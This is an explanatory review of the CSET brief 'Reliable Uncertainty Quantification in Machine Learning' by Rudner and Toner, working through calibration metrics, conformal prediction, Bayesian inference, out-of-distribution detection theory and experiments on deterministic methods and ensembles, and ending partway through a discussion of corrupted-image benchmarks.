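# "Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning": The CSET Brief by Rudner and Toner and the Evidence for It

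## What the brief says

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model report how likely its output is to be wrong. A machine learning model learns patterns from example data and uses them to make predictions about new cases, such as whether an eye scan shows disease or which word comes next in a sentence. Most models attach a confidence score to each prediction. The reliability of that score is a separate problem from the quality of the predictions, and it is much older than current AI. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, says researchers have studied it for three-quarters of a century.

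In June 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a short introduction for policymakers. The brief explains what it would take for systems to "know what they don't know", why this is hard, and which methods attempt it. It is the fifth in a series whose first four instalments date from 2021. Tim G. J. Rudner was then a non-resident fellow at CSET and a faculty fellow at New York University; CSET now lists him as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. Helen Toner was CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, and CSET's page *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director. Searches by title found no reviews or citations of the brief.

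The series divides AI safety problems into three kinds, which CSET set out in the opening brief. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that its human operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that its behaviour matches what its designers intended. The 2021 briefs fit this scheme neatly. For instance, Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, present interpretability, the study of how to understand a model's decisions, as a means to assurance. In 2024 they recall the three kinds of problem but do not assign uncertainty to any of them. It seems to belong to both robustness and assurance, because a warning in an unfamiliar setting helps keep a system within safe limits, and a confidence score gives an operator some information about the output.

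Other researchers divide the field differently. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) put anomaly detection in a separate category called monitoring, which covers identifying hazards. They note that an anomaly detector can trigger a fail-safe when a model encounters an unfamiliar and highly uncertain situation. Monitoring is arguably a better category for the subject, since warning that a model may fail at a task doesn't make the model better at it.

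Rudner and Toner begin with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Users found that it could debug code and write scenes for *Seinfeld*. But when asked for the fastest marine mammal, it named the peregrine falcon, which is a bird, then the sailfish, which is a fish, and then the falcon again. Rudner and Toner propose that systems should recognise when they are likely to be wrong. A chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a self-driving car could sound an alarm in a scene it cannot handle.

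CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a one-page summary of the brief, makes the most explicit case for calling this a safety matter. Good uncertainty estimates can stop people from relying too heavily on AI outputs, and they can make a system less likely to take harmful actions in unusual circumstances. Both benefits depend on a person or other software acting on the estimate. In the brief itself, Rudner and Toner go a little further and imagine a system that is useful where it performs well and "harmless" where it does not. That is too strong, because an alarm makes a car safer only if a driver is ready to take the wheel or the car can stop itself.

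### Calibration and how to measure it

Rudner and Toner want a model that is usually right and doesn't signal high uncertainty too often or too rarely. A model that signals high uncertainty on cases it could handle is of little use, and one that sometimes fails without warning defeats the purpose. The technical term is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. Their example is a model that estimates the probability of retinal disease from an eye scan. If the model is calibrated, half of the scans it scores at 50% show disease, as do 80% of those it scores at 80%. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% score differently from one with a 0.1% score, although neither scan counts as "likely diseased".

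The score in this example is the probability of disease, whereas confidence usually means the probability that the model's answer is right. With only two possible answers, a 30% chance of disease means answering "healthy" with 70% confidence.

Lane explains that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. If ten cases all have a confidence of 0.7 and the model gets seven of them right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. A single scan can't show whether a model is calibrated, because the patient turns out to be either ill or well, and a score of 0.7 is off by 0.3 or by 0.7. Real scores vary, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the outcomes. Plotting outcomes against confidence gives a reliability diagram, where a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below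 it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and actual frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{frequency}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose the model scores 100 scans at 80%, and 60 of these are diseased. It scores another 100 at 30%, and 30 are diseased. The gap is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, and each bin holds half the scans, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

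The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for disease and 0 for health:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Each diseased scan in the 80% group adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each healthy one adds 0.64. In the 30% group the figures are 0.49 and 0.09. The sum over all 200 scans is 49, so the Brier score is 49 ÷ 200 = 0.245. If the model had scored the 80% group at 60%, its true rate, the Brier score would have been 0.225 and the ECE zero, and lower is better for both.

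A low ECE does not make a model useful, though. If 20% of a clinic's scans show disease, a model that ignores the image and always answers "20%" has an ECE of zero, because exactly 20% of the scans it scores at 20% are diseased. But every patient gets the same score, so the doctor can't use it to tell who is more likely to have the disease. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls such a classifier "perfectly-calibrated but useless".

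Compare it with a second model at the same clinic. Out of 1,000 scans, this one scores 200 at 80%, of which 160 are diseased, and 800 at 5%, of which 40 are diseased. Its ECE is also zero, but it has separated most of the sick from most of the healthy. The Brier score registers the difference: 0.16 for the constant model and 0.07 for the second. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the formula behind this:

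Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + lack of calibration

The variance depends only on the patients, and here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Sharpness measures how much the disease rate differs between groups of patients who get different predictions. It is zero for the constant model, which puts all patients in one group. For the second model it is 0.09, which lowers the score to 0.07.

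Judging models by ECE alone can therefore favor the worse one. On the 200 scans of the earlier example, a model that always answered "45%" would have an ECE of zero, against 0.10 for the model that told two groups apart. The constant model's Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.2475 against 0.245. Small samples also make ECE less reliable, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and frequency. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the base rate can give a lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that ECE changes with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify.

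Rudner and Toner write that a well-calibrated system is useful because it lets users account for how likely a prediction is to be correct. The constant model is a counterexample, because it can be calibrated while giving every case the same score. Rudner and Toner do ask from the start for a model that generally predicts correctly, and the doctor in their example has scores of 0.1% and 30% to choose between, so they take sharpness for granted. But a policymaker who relied on the brief and wrote "must be calibrated" into a procurement rule would not have required sharpness.

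### Unfamiliar data

Rudner and Toner think good calibration is achievable in the laboratory but harder to guarantee outside it, because of distribution shift. This is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Their example is a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for snow, but they cannot anticipate every change, and a model that was calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on data that differ in some meaningful way. Even the constant model loses its calibration if it is moved to a clinic where 5% of scans are diseased, because its "20%" is then fifteen points too high, although the model itself has not changed.

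Some shifts do no damage. The second brief in CSET's series gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures and will probably manage colour ones too. But a cat-and-dog classifier cannot correctly label a fish, because it has no label for fish. The fish is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind absent from the training data, and often one that none of the model's labels fits. Snow in Boston is a different problem, because a pedestrian in the snow is still a pedestrian and the model has that label. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) accordingly lists robustness to distribution shift, calibration and out-of-distribution detection as separate properties, whereas the 2024 brief mostly treats them as one difficulty.

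Rudner and Toner argue against treating the score a classifier gives each possible answer as a reliable measure of its uncertainty. Developers train classifiers to produce accurate outputs, not calibrated probabilities, so there is "no particular reason" to think that an answer with a score of 99.9% is more likely to be right than one with 95%. In an endnote, they acknowledge that the usual training objective does discourage a model, to some extent, from being confident and wrong on its training data. In the main text, they deny that the scores even rank answers reliably, which is a stronger claim than the endnote warrants. It is also stronger than saying the scores are poorly calibrated, and experiments can check it.

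Their other reason is that a model can be built with no way to indicate that none of its categories apply. A model that reads handwritten zip codes gives a score to each of the ten digits, and the scores must sum to one. If the image shows a squashed insect instead of a digit, the model still has to divide 100% among the digits. The most uncertain output it can give is 10% for each, which would indicate an unclear digit rather than the absence of one.

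Adding an eleventh option, "none of the above", would not reliably solve the problem, because a model learns a category from examples, and developers have no collection that represents everything other than digits that a zip code reader might be shown. They can gather examples of insects and coffee stains, and the model may learn to reject those. Rudner and Toner argue that this gives no assurance about the next unforeseen object, and that nobody can verify in advance how the model will respond to it.

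### Methods, advice and outlook

Rudner and Toner sort the existing methods into four families. Deterministic methods train a model to show high uncertainty on selected data unlike the data it is meant to handle. Ensembling trains several models and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Conformal prediction produces ranges that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate, as long as new data come from the same source as the earlier data. Bayesian inference puts a probability distribution over a model's parameters instead of giving them fixed values. For modern neural networks, this is feasible only as an approximation.

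Rudner and Toner conclude that none of these methods is reliable under conditions that nobody foresaw, but that they are still worth having. Developers can add them to ordinary training as an extra layer of safety, and, according to the brief, research has shown that they improve uncertainty estimates "in most settings". Rudner and Toner cite nothing for that last claim, although much of their practical case depends on it. A method that works in most settings will catch many errors if most of them are ordinary misreadings of ordinary scans, but it may miss the serious ones if those come from unforeseen conditions, the equivalent of snow in Boston.

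Rudner and Toner advise that operators need to be able to interpret the estimates and know when they may be unreliable. Interface design and user training can make a large difference. Designers should assume that a model showing high confidence may still be wrong, because the situation may be outside what it was trained and tested on. Rudner and Toner propose no numerical standard or regulation.

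In their outlook, Rudner and Toner discuss large language models, the technology behind chatbots, where one question can have many correct answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both correctly name the capital of France, but the model has to predict different words for each. They expect no perfect solution, for language or anything else, and think that systems that can identify their limits with complete certainty may never exist. They also predict that uncertainty quantification will play a "crucial role" in making language models safer and more reliable in the near future, and that it will move from basic research to practical engineering. Developers' published reports give that forecast little support so far. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the documentation for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety results but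 no measurement of calibration.

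## What can be proved

Rudner and Toner write that some methods could in theory give watertight guarantees about a model's uncertainty, but that nobody can currently produce one without "unrealistic assumptions". They rely on careful testing instead. Whether they are right depends on what a guarantee promises and which assumptions count as unrealistic, and the answer varies a lot between methods.

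### The training loss

Ordinary training comes with no guarantee of calibration. Rudner and Toner put this down to training that aims for accuracy, but most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy, which does depend on the probabilities. Each training example adds a penalty of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the true chance of disease is *p* and the model states *q*, the average penalty is

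$$L(q) = -p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The expected log loss is lowest when the stated probability *q* equals the true probability *p*. For scans of which 80% show disease, the average loss is 0.50 for stating 80%, 0.59 for stating 60%, and 0.93 for stating 99%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is another. A model that gives these scans a 51% chance of disease is exactly as accurate as one that gives them 99%, because both answer "diseased".

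The brief's main text therefore misdescribes the objective. Its endnote is more accurate but says, presumably by mistake, that training aims for a "high" cross-entropy, when it actually aims for a low one.

Cross-entropy also gives some reason to expect an answer scored at 99.9% to be right more often than one scored at 95%, which Rudner and Toner deny. The penalty for a wrong answer is 6.9 at 99.9% confidence and 3.0 at 95%, while the extra confidence lowers the penalty for a right answer by only 0.05. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore lowers the average penalty only if fewer than about 1.3% of such answers are wrong.

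Trained networks can still be badly calibrated, because the argument for *q* = *p* concerns the average penalty over all the cases a model might meet, whereas training minimises the average over a finite set of examples. Suppose the training data contain ten nearly identical scans, eight of them diseased. A simple model that can't tell them apart minimises its penalty by giving each one an 80% probability of disease. A large neural network can memorise incidental details of each image, give the eight diseased scans almost 100% and the two healthy ones almost 0%, and bring its penalty close to zero. Once a network gets every training example right, more confidence always lowers the penalty. But the incidental details don't help predict disease in new scans, so the network will be wrong more often than its scores imply.

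A model may also be too simple to represent the true probabilities, or training may stop before it reaches the minimum. Even a minimum for San Francisco may not be a minimum for Boston. So the brief's conclusion holds, though its reasoning is wrong. The correction is useful because, if a network's training examples are a poor guide to its errors, developers can measure those errors on examples it has not seen.

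### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does this, and it comes with a proof. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Apply it to *n* other cases, the calibration set, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick number (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired hit rate.
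4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus the chosen error.

The guarantee is that

$$P(\text{the range contains the true value}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The brief's example is a forecast of the day's maximum temperature with a 95% target. Suppose the forecaster has 19 past errors. Since 0.95 × 20 = 19, the procedure uses the 19th smallest error, which is the largest. If that error was 3ºF, a forecast of 85ºF becomes a range of 82ºF to 88ºF.

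The proof for this case compares today's error, still unknown, with the 19 past ones. If today is no different in kind from the other days, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The temperature falls outside the range only if today's error is the largest, which has probability 1/20. The hit rate is therefore exactly 95% if there are no ties. With only 18 past errors, the rule would still require a nineteenth, so the range would have to be infinite.

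This argument doesn't depend on the forecasting model. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data very badly and the sample is small. A bad model produces wide ranges. If its largest past error was 20ºF, the range would run from 65ºF to 105ºF, which is valid but nearly useless.

The proof requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but nineteen days in July followed by one in January do not, because the January day would be easy to identify as the last.

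The guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose one day in ten is stormy. Ranges that contain the temperature on every calm day but on only half of the stormy ones still reach the promised 95% overall (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). A forecaster can get a guarantee for each group chosen in advance by computing a separate threshold from that group's past errors, provided there are enough of them. This can't be done for every individual case, so a doctor can't get a conformal guarantee for a particular patient. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method with guaranteed coverage at almost every input, whatever the data, would need ranges of infinite expected length at any input that never recurs exactly.

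The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. Rudner and Toner describe the guarantee as meaning that 95 out of 100 similar predictions will fall within the range, which is a little too strong for a forecaster who keeps reusing the same 19 errors. If those errors happened to be small, the ranges will be too narrow from then on. If the days are independent, the chance that the long-run hit rate is below 90% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 999 past errors, the hit rate would almost always be between 93% and 97%.

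Rudner and Toner say that the new data must come from exactly the same process as the training data, which is stricter than split conformal prediction requires. Their condition is right for full conformal prediction, an older version that uses the same data for training and calibration and needs more computation because it retrains the model for every candidate answer. In the split version, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, only the calibration cases and the new case have to be exchangeable with each other, given the training data, so the model can be trained on data from any source.

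So a forecasting model from California can have valid ranges in a Boston winter if the 19 errors come from that winter. Rudner and Toner worry about a scan classifier being moved to a hospital with different equipment, but the new hospital could label some of its own scans and recalibrate. They also write that the standard assumptions would fail in all of their example applications. This seems right for a car's first snowstorm, but not for a lasting change that somebody has noticed. Recalibrating requires fresh labelled data, at least 19 cases for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target, and conditions that stay the same afterwards.

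### When the inputs shift

Sometimes the new place has plenty of inputs but no labels yet. Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to this situation for one kind of change, covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common while the relation between input and answer stays the same. Their method weights each past error by how much more common its input is in the new setting:

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{likelihood of input } x \text{ in the new data}}{\text{likelihood of input } x \text{ in the calibration data}}$$

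If it snowed on 10% of the calibration days and will snow on half of the new ones, an error from a snowy day gets a weight of 5 and an error from a dry day gets 0.56. The forecaster adds the new day to the list as an infinitely large error with its own weight, because its real error is unknown. The forecaster then picks the smallest error that is at least as large as 95% of the errors on the list, measured by weight rather than by count.

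This makes the method need more data. If two of the 19 past errors came from snowy days, the total weight on a new snowy day is about 24.4, and the new day accounts for 5 of that, or 20%. This exceeds the 5% that a 95% target allows, so the range is infinite. With 100 past errors, ten of them from snowy days, the new day's share falls to 4.8% and the range becomes finite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test data and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Because the true ratio is unknown in practice, they also estimated it by training a classifier to tell old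 inputs from new ones, which gave 91.0% coverage.

That result is encouraging, but the problem was easy. The researchers had built the shift so that the relation between input and answer stayed the same, and there were only five variables. The method also requires that every kind of input in the new data could have appeared in the calibration data. If the calibration days come from a place where it never snows, weighting them cannot correct for snowy days in the new data.

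With more variables, the estimated ratios tend to become extreme and a few calibration cases dominate. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) try to make weighting practical in this situation. Instead of estimating the ratios, they choose weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the new inputs on average, and they cap each weight. A selective version makes no prediction for new inputs that have too little in common with the calibration data.

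They tested it on five sets of drug-like molecules, using the 15% of molecules least like the rest as the new data. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, ordinary conformal prediction missed its target coverage by 41 percentage points on average. Weights from a classifier cut this to 7 points, the new weights to 5, and the selective version to 1.5. Across the five sets, the selective version's average miss was 55% smaller than that of CoDrug, an earlier weighting method.

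Most of that gain comes from declining to answer, since the selective version kept only about half of the molecules. Without selection, the improvement over CoDrug is about 19%, based on the averages of the published results. On a dataset about which molecules pass from the blood into the brain, even the selective version missed the coverage target by 21 points. The exact guarantee also no longer holds when the weights are estimated. Laghuvarapu and colleagues instead prove that coverage approaches the target as the data grow, if the weighted inputs come to match the new ones and no small group of cases dominates.

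Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, a title that seems to contradict the brief. They show that a suitably weighted conformal range has valid coverage for any data with a joint probability density, exchangeable or not. But computing the weights requires knowing that density, and in the general case it means evaluating every possible ordering of the data, about 2.4 billion billion for 19 past days and one new one. Prinster and colleagues themselves call the general form impractical.

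Their method becomes workable when an AI system causes the shift through its own choices, such as which protein to test next, because the system's designers know the probabilities behind those choices. In simulated protein design, the method kept coverage at or above the target where standard methods fell below it, though some of its ranges were infinitely wide. The assumption is quite realistic here, but the designers control this kind of shift, so it is nearly the opposite of an unknown unknown.

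### Bayesian inference

Rudner and Toner's strongest positive claim is that Bayesian inference would be "guaranteed to provide an accurate representation of a model's predictive uncertainty" if one could carry it out exactly.

The calculation starts with a prior, *p*(θ), which states how plausible each setting of the model's parameters θ is before any data arrive, and an observation model, *p*(*D* | θ), which states how likely the data *D* would be under each setting. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

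$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

To predict an answer *y* for a new input *x*, the model averages over all the settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Suppose a self-driving car's vision model has only two candidate settings, A and B, which are equally plausible at the start. If the data are three times as likely under A, the posterior probability is 75% for A and 25% for B. Both settings recognise pedestrians on San Francisco streets, but for a blurred shape in the snow, A gives "pedestrian" a 95% probability and B gives it 15%. The predictive probability is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 15% = 75%. This is lower than A's 95% because the data have not ruled out B.

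"Guaranteed" could mean that the 75% follows from the model's assumptions. In that sense the guarantee holds, because by Bayes' theorem anyone who accepts the prior and the observation model has to accept the 75%. It could also mean that the figure is correct about the world, so that 75% of such shapes turn out to be pedestrians. That is guaranteed only if the assumptions themselves are right. If the true parameters were a random draw from the prior, and the data arose as the observation model describes, the predictions would be calibrated on average over such draws.

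Exact inference from wrong assumptions can produce badly wrong results. Suppose a model allows a clinic's disease rate to be only 10% or 20%, when the true rate is 50%. After 100 scans, 50 of which show disease, the correctly calculated posterior favours 20% over 10% by about three trillion to one. The model will give the next patient a 20% risk with almost no uncertainty about the rate, and more data will only reduce that uncertainty further.

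Rudner and Toner seem to mean faithfulness, since they write of "a model's predictive uncertainty", and they mention both the prior and the observation model in an endnote. But they don't say that the guarantee depends on these assumptions, so a policymaker could easily take it as a promise about the world. The condition is hard to meet for neural networks, because hardly anyone has real beliefs about the plausible values of a single weight among millions. Researchers therefore usually choose a prior for convenience, often a bell curve centred on zero.

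Exact inference is also infeasible for such networks, as the brief says. The term *p*(*D*) in Bayes' theorem sums over every possible setting, and just 100 parameters with ten candidate values each would give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. One common shortcut, variational inference, replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as an independent bell curve for each parameter. If A and B are far apart, a narrow bell curve around A leaves out B, and the car's 75% becomes 95%. Another shortcut draws random samples from the posterior. It would find both settings if it ran forever, but a run of practical length may never reach B.

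Rudner and Toner are right that approximation loses faithfulness to the exact answer. But it doesn't remove an unconditional guarantee about the world, because exact inference never provided one. An approximation may even be better calibrated than the exact answer if the assumptions were poor. Developers who want a guarantee can apply split conformal prediction to the outputs of an approximate Bayesian model, since the conformal proof holds for any model.

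### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A conformal guarantee for digits doesn't apply when the zip code reader is given an image of a squashed insect, because no digit is the correct answer. The system would have to recognise that the image doesn't show a digit.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, for any unfamiliar inputs within a stated range of possibilities.

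If that range includes everything, the answer is no, because new inputs can overlap with the training data. A handwritten letter O can look exactly like a zero, so a detector that rejects the letter must also reject some zeros. The right trade-off depends on how often stray letters turn up, which can't be learned from a training set of digits. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed across all such cases unless the set of detectors it chooses from is trivial.

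Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the detectors have limited flexibility, in a technical sense that fits ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, and can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. In ordinary classification, the same limit normally makes learning possible. Fang and colleagues prove similar results when the detector only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones (the AUC measure), so choosing the threshold more carefully would not solve the problem.

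They also find that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when the unfamiliar inputs are far from the familiar ones, as photographs are from handwritten digits. It may not be learnable when the two are close, as with photographs of different everyday objects. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, partly because they require less of a detector. They distinguish the goal of eventually reaching a low error rate, after a number of examples that depends on the data, from the goal of being able to state in advance how many examples will be enough. The results below all assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap.

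| Further assumption | Does the detector eventually succeed? | Can designers state the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | No |
| A known minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs also lie within a known distance of one another |
| The familiar or the unfamiliar data have a smooth density, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
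| The familiar inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in general, with two or more input variables | No |
| The familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | Not in general, even on that condition |

The result in the first row is more pessimistic than the earlier theory. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a lack of overlap isn't enough even with no limit on the detector's flexibility, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Fang and co-authors. However many examples the detector has seen, the unfamiliar inputs could still be in infinitely many places, some of them right beside the examples.

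This difficulty disappears if every non-digit differs from every real digit by more than a known amount. The detector can then accept any image within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an insect, though it will reject unusual digits until its training data includes similar ones. The number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels, so a detector that is learnable in theory may still be impractical to train.

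A smooth density works for a related reason. Familiar data thin out gradually towards the edge of their region, so the detector can accept only inputs from the parts where examples are plentiful. This case matters most for the brief because it allows familiar and unfamiliar inputs to be close together, which Fang and colleagues' theory had left open.

These theorems support the core of the brief's argument about "none of the above". A system that has seen only digits cannot learn to reject everything else without an added assumption about what those other inputs look like. The theorems support the argument less directly for the deterministic methods the brief describes, because both papers exclude training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

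Whether the assumptions are unrealistic depends on the task. The designers of a zip code reader could use the gap condition only if they knew how much a digit differs from objects that nobody has thought of yet, so "unrealistic" seems fair in that case. But the theorems concern the worst case within each range of possibilities, and real data may be easier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because the data and the benchmarks happen to have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. If so, a high benchmark score is weak evidence about how a detector will do on inputs without those properties.

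## Experiments on image classifiers

Rudner and Toner write that methods for improving a model's uncertainty estimates succeed "in most settings". This could mean that the methods usually give better estimates than an ordinary network, or that their estimates are usually good enough to act on. Experiments give the first, weaker claim a fair amount of support, but results on retinal scans, the brief's main example, cast doubt on the stronger one.

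### Deterministic methods

A deterministic method estimates uncertainty from a single run of one network with fixed parameters, so it takes little compute to use. Rudner and Toner describe it as training with selected unfamiliar examples, for instance from a second dataset, and object that such examples can't cover everything. As an example of a deterministic method, they cite the one van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues proposed in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020).

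In their endnote, Rudner and Toner describe this as a paper on predicting retinal disease and cite its fourth table, on calibration error. But the paper has only three tables, none of them about calibration error, and no retinal images. The retina benchmark discussed below matches the endnote's description, so they probably mixed up two references.

Nor does the method match the brief's main text, because van Amersfoort and colleagues train on one dataset only. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and learns a central point for every class. The score for class *c* depends on the distance *d* between the image's features and that class's centre:

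$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{d_c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The network picks the class with the nearest centre, and a low score for that class means high uncertainty. With σ = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, a digit at a distance of 0.05 from its centre scores 0.88. A squashed insect at a distance of 0.3 from all ten centres scores 0.01 for every digit. Because the scores don't have to sum to one, the network can indicate "none of the above", unlike the brief's zip code reader.

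The method works only if the insect's features are far from the centres. A network trained to classify may give very different images the same features, because it can do so without doing worse on the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the scores to change when the image changes. They acknowledge their explanation of why this helps is speculative.

The experiments used AUC, here the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. With the new method, a network trained on pictures of clothing and then shown handwritten digits scored 0.955, compared with 0.861 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.843 for a single ordinary one. The advantage over the ensemble disappeared on a harder pair, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and street-view house numbers. There the new method scored 0.927,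 the ensemble 0.933 and the ordinary network 0.906. Without the penalty, the new method scored only 0.861.

The clothing experiment also used a third dataset, of printed letters, but only to choose the strength of the penalty. For CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the strength by checking how well the uncertainty separated right from wrong answers on familiar images. They did this because nobody has a stand-in dataset for a scan that shows a new type of disease, a concern close to the brief's own.

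The brief's objection therefore doesn't apply to this method, but a different one does. Suppose a model receives two measurements, and only the first predicts the diagnosis. When the second is suddenly a thousand standard deviations from normal, the model should probably raise an alarm if that measurement is a blood test, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet, as van Amersfoort and colleagues put it. Which case applies can't be determined from the training labels, and training encourages a classifier to ignore the second measurement in both cases.

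The method was also hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training initially failed on two image collections with many more classes, and worked only after the researchers replaced the penalty and tuned the settings carefully. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed a simpler successor in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021). They train a fairly ordinary network, constrained so that different images keep different features, then measure how densely the training examples fill the region around a new image's features. This method matched ensembles on several benchmarks, again without any unfamiliar training data. However, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the reliability of such methods depends on the network's architecture and training.

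### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble consists of several networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of their predictions. The networks give similar answers on familiar images but may differ on unfamiliar ones. Rudner and Toner therefore say that the standard deviation of the networks' predictions expresses the ensemble's uncertainty.

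The standard deviation captures only part of the uncertainty, the disagreement between models. If five models all give a scan a 50% chance of disease, the standard deviation is zero, even though the prediction leaves it completely unclear whether the patient is ill. It would also be zero if all five gave a 99% chance.

Researchers separate two kinds of uncertainty here. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the data, as when a handwritten 3 looks just like an 8. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. The usual measure is entropy, which for two possible answers runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (50:50). The total splits exactly:

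entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement between members

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy measures the aleatoric part and the disagreement measures the epistemic part.

| Five predicted chances of disease | Standard deviation | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 99% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
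| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 10% | 0.36 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The standard deviation is a reasonable measure of disagreement, and astronomers use it that way in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). But the brief's question is how likely a prediction is to be wrong, and total uncertainty is a better measure of that because either kind of uncertainty can cause an error.

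No formula helps when all the members of an ensemble are confidently wrong together, a danger that Rudner and Toner point out. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show this on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. Every member separated the groups with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was uncertain near that line and confident everywhere else, even far from any training point.

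### Corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which the brief doesn't cite, is probably the best early support for "in most settings". Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared a range of methods on images, text and online advertising data. They corrupted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at 5 strengths each.

Every method's estimates got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not carry over to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling, which rescales a trained network's scores by a single number fitted to held-out data, showed this most clearly. Its calibration error was low on ordinary images and much higher on heavily corrupted ones. On the advertising data, it had a worse Brier score under shift than the uncorrected network.

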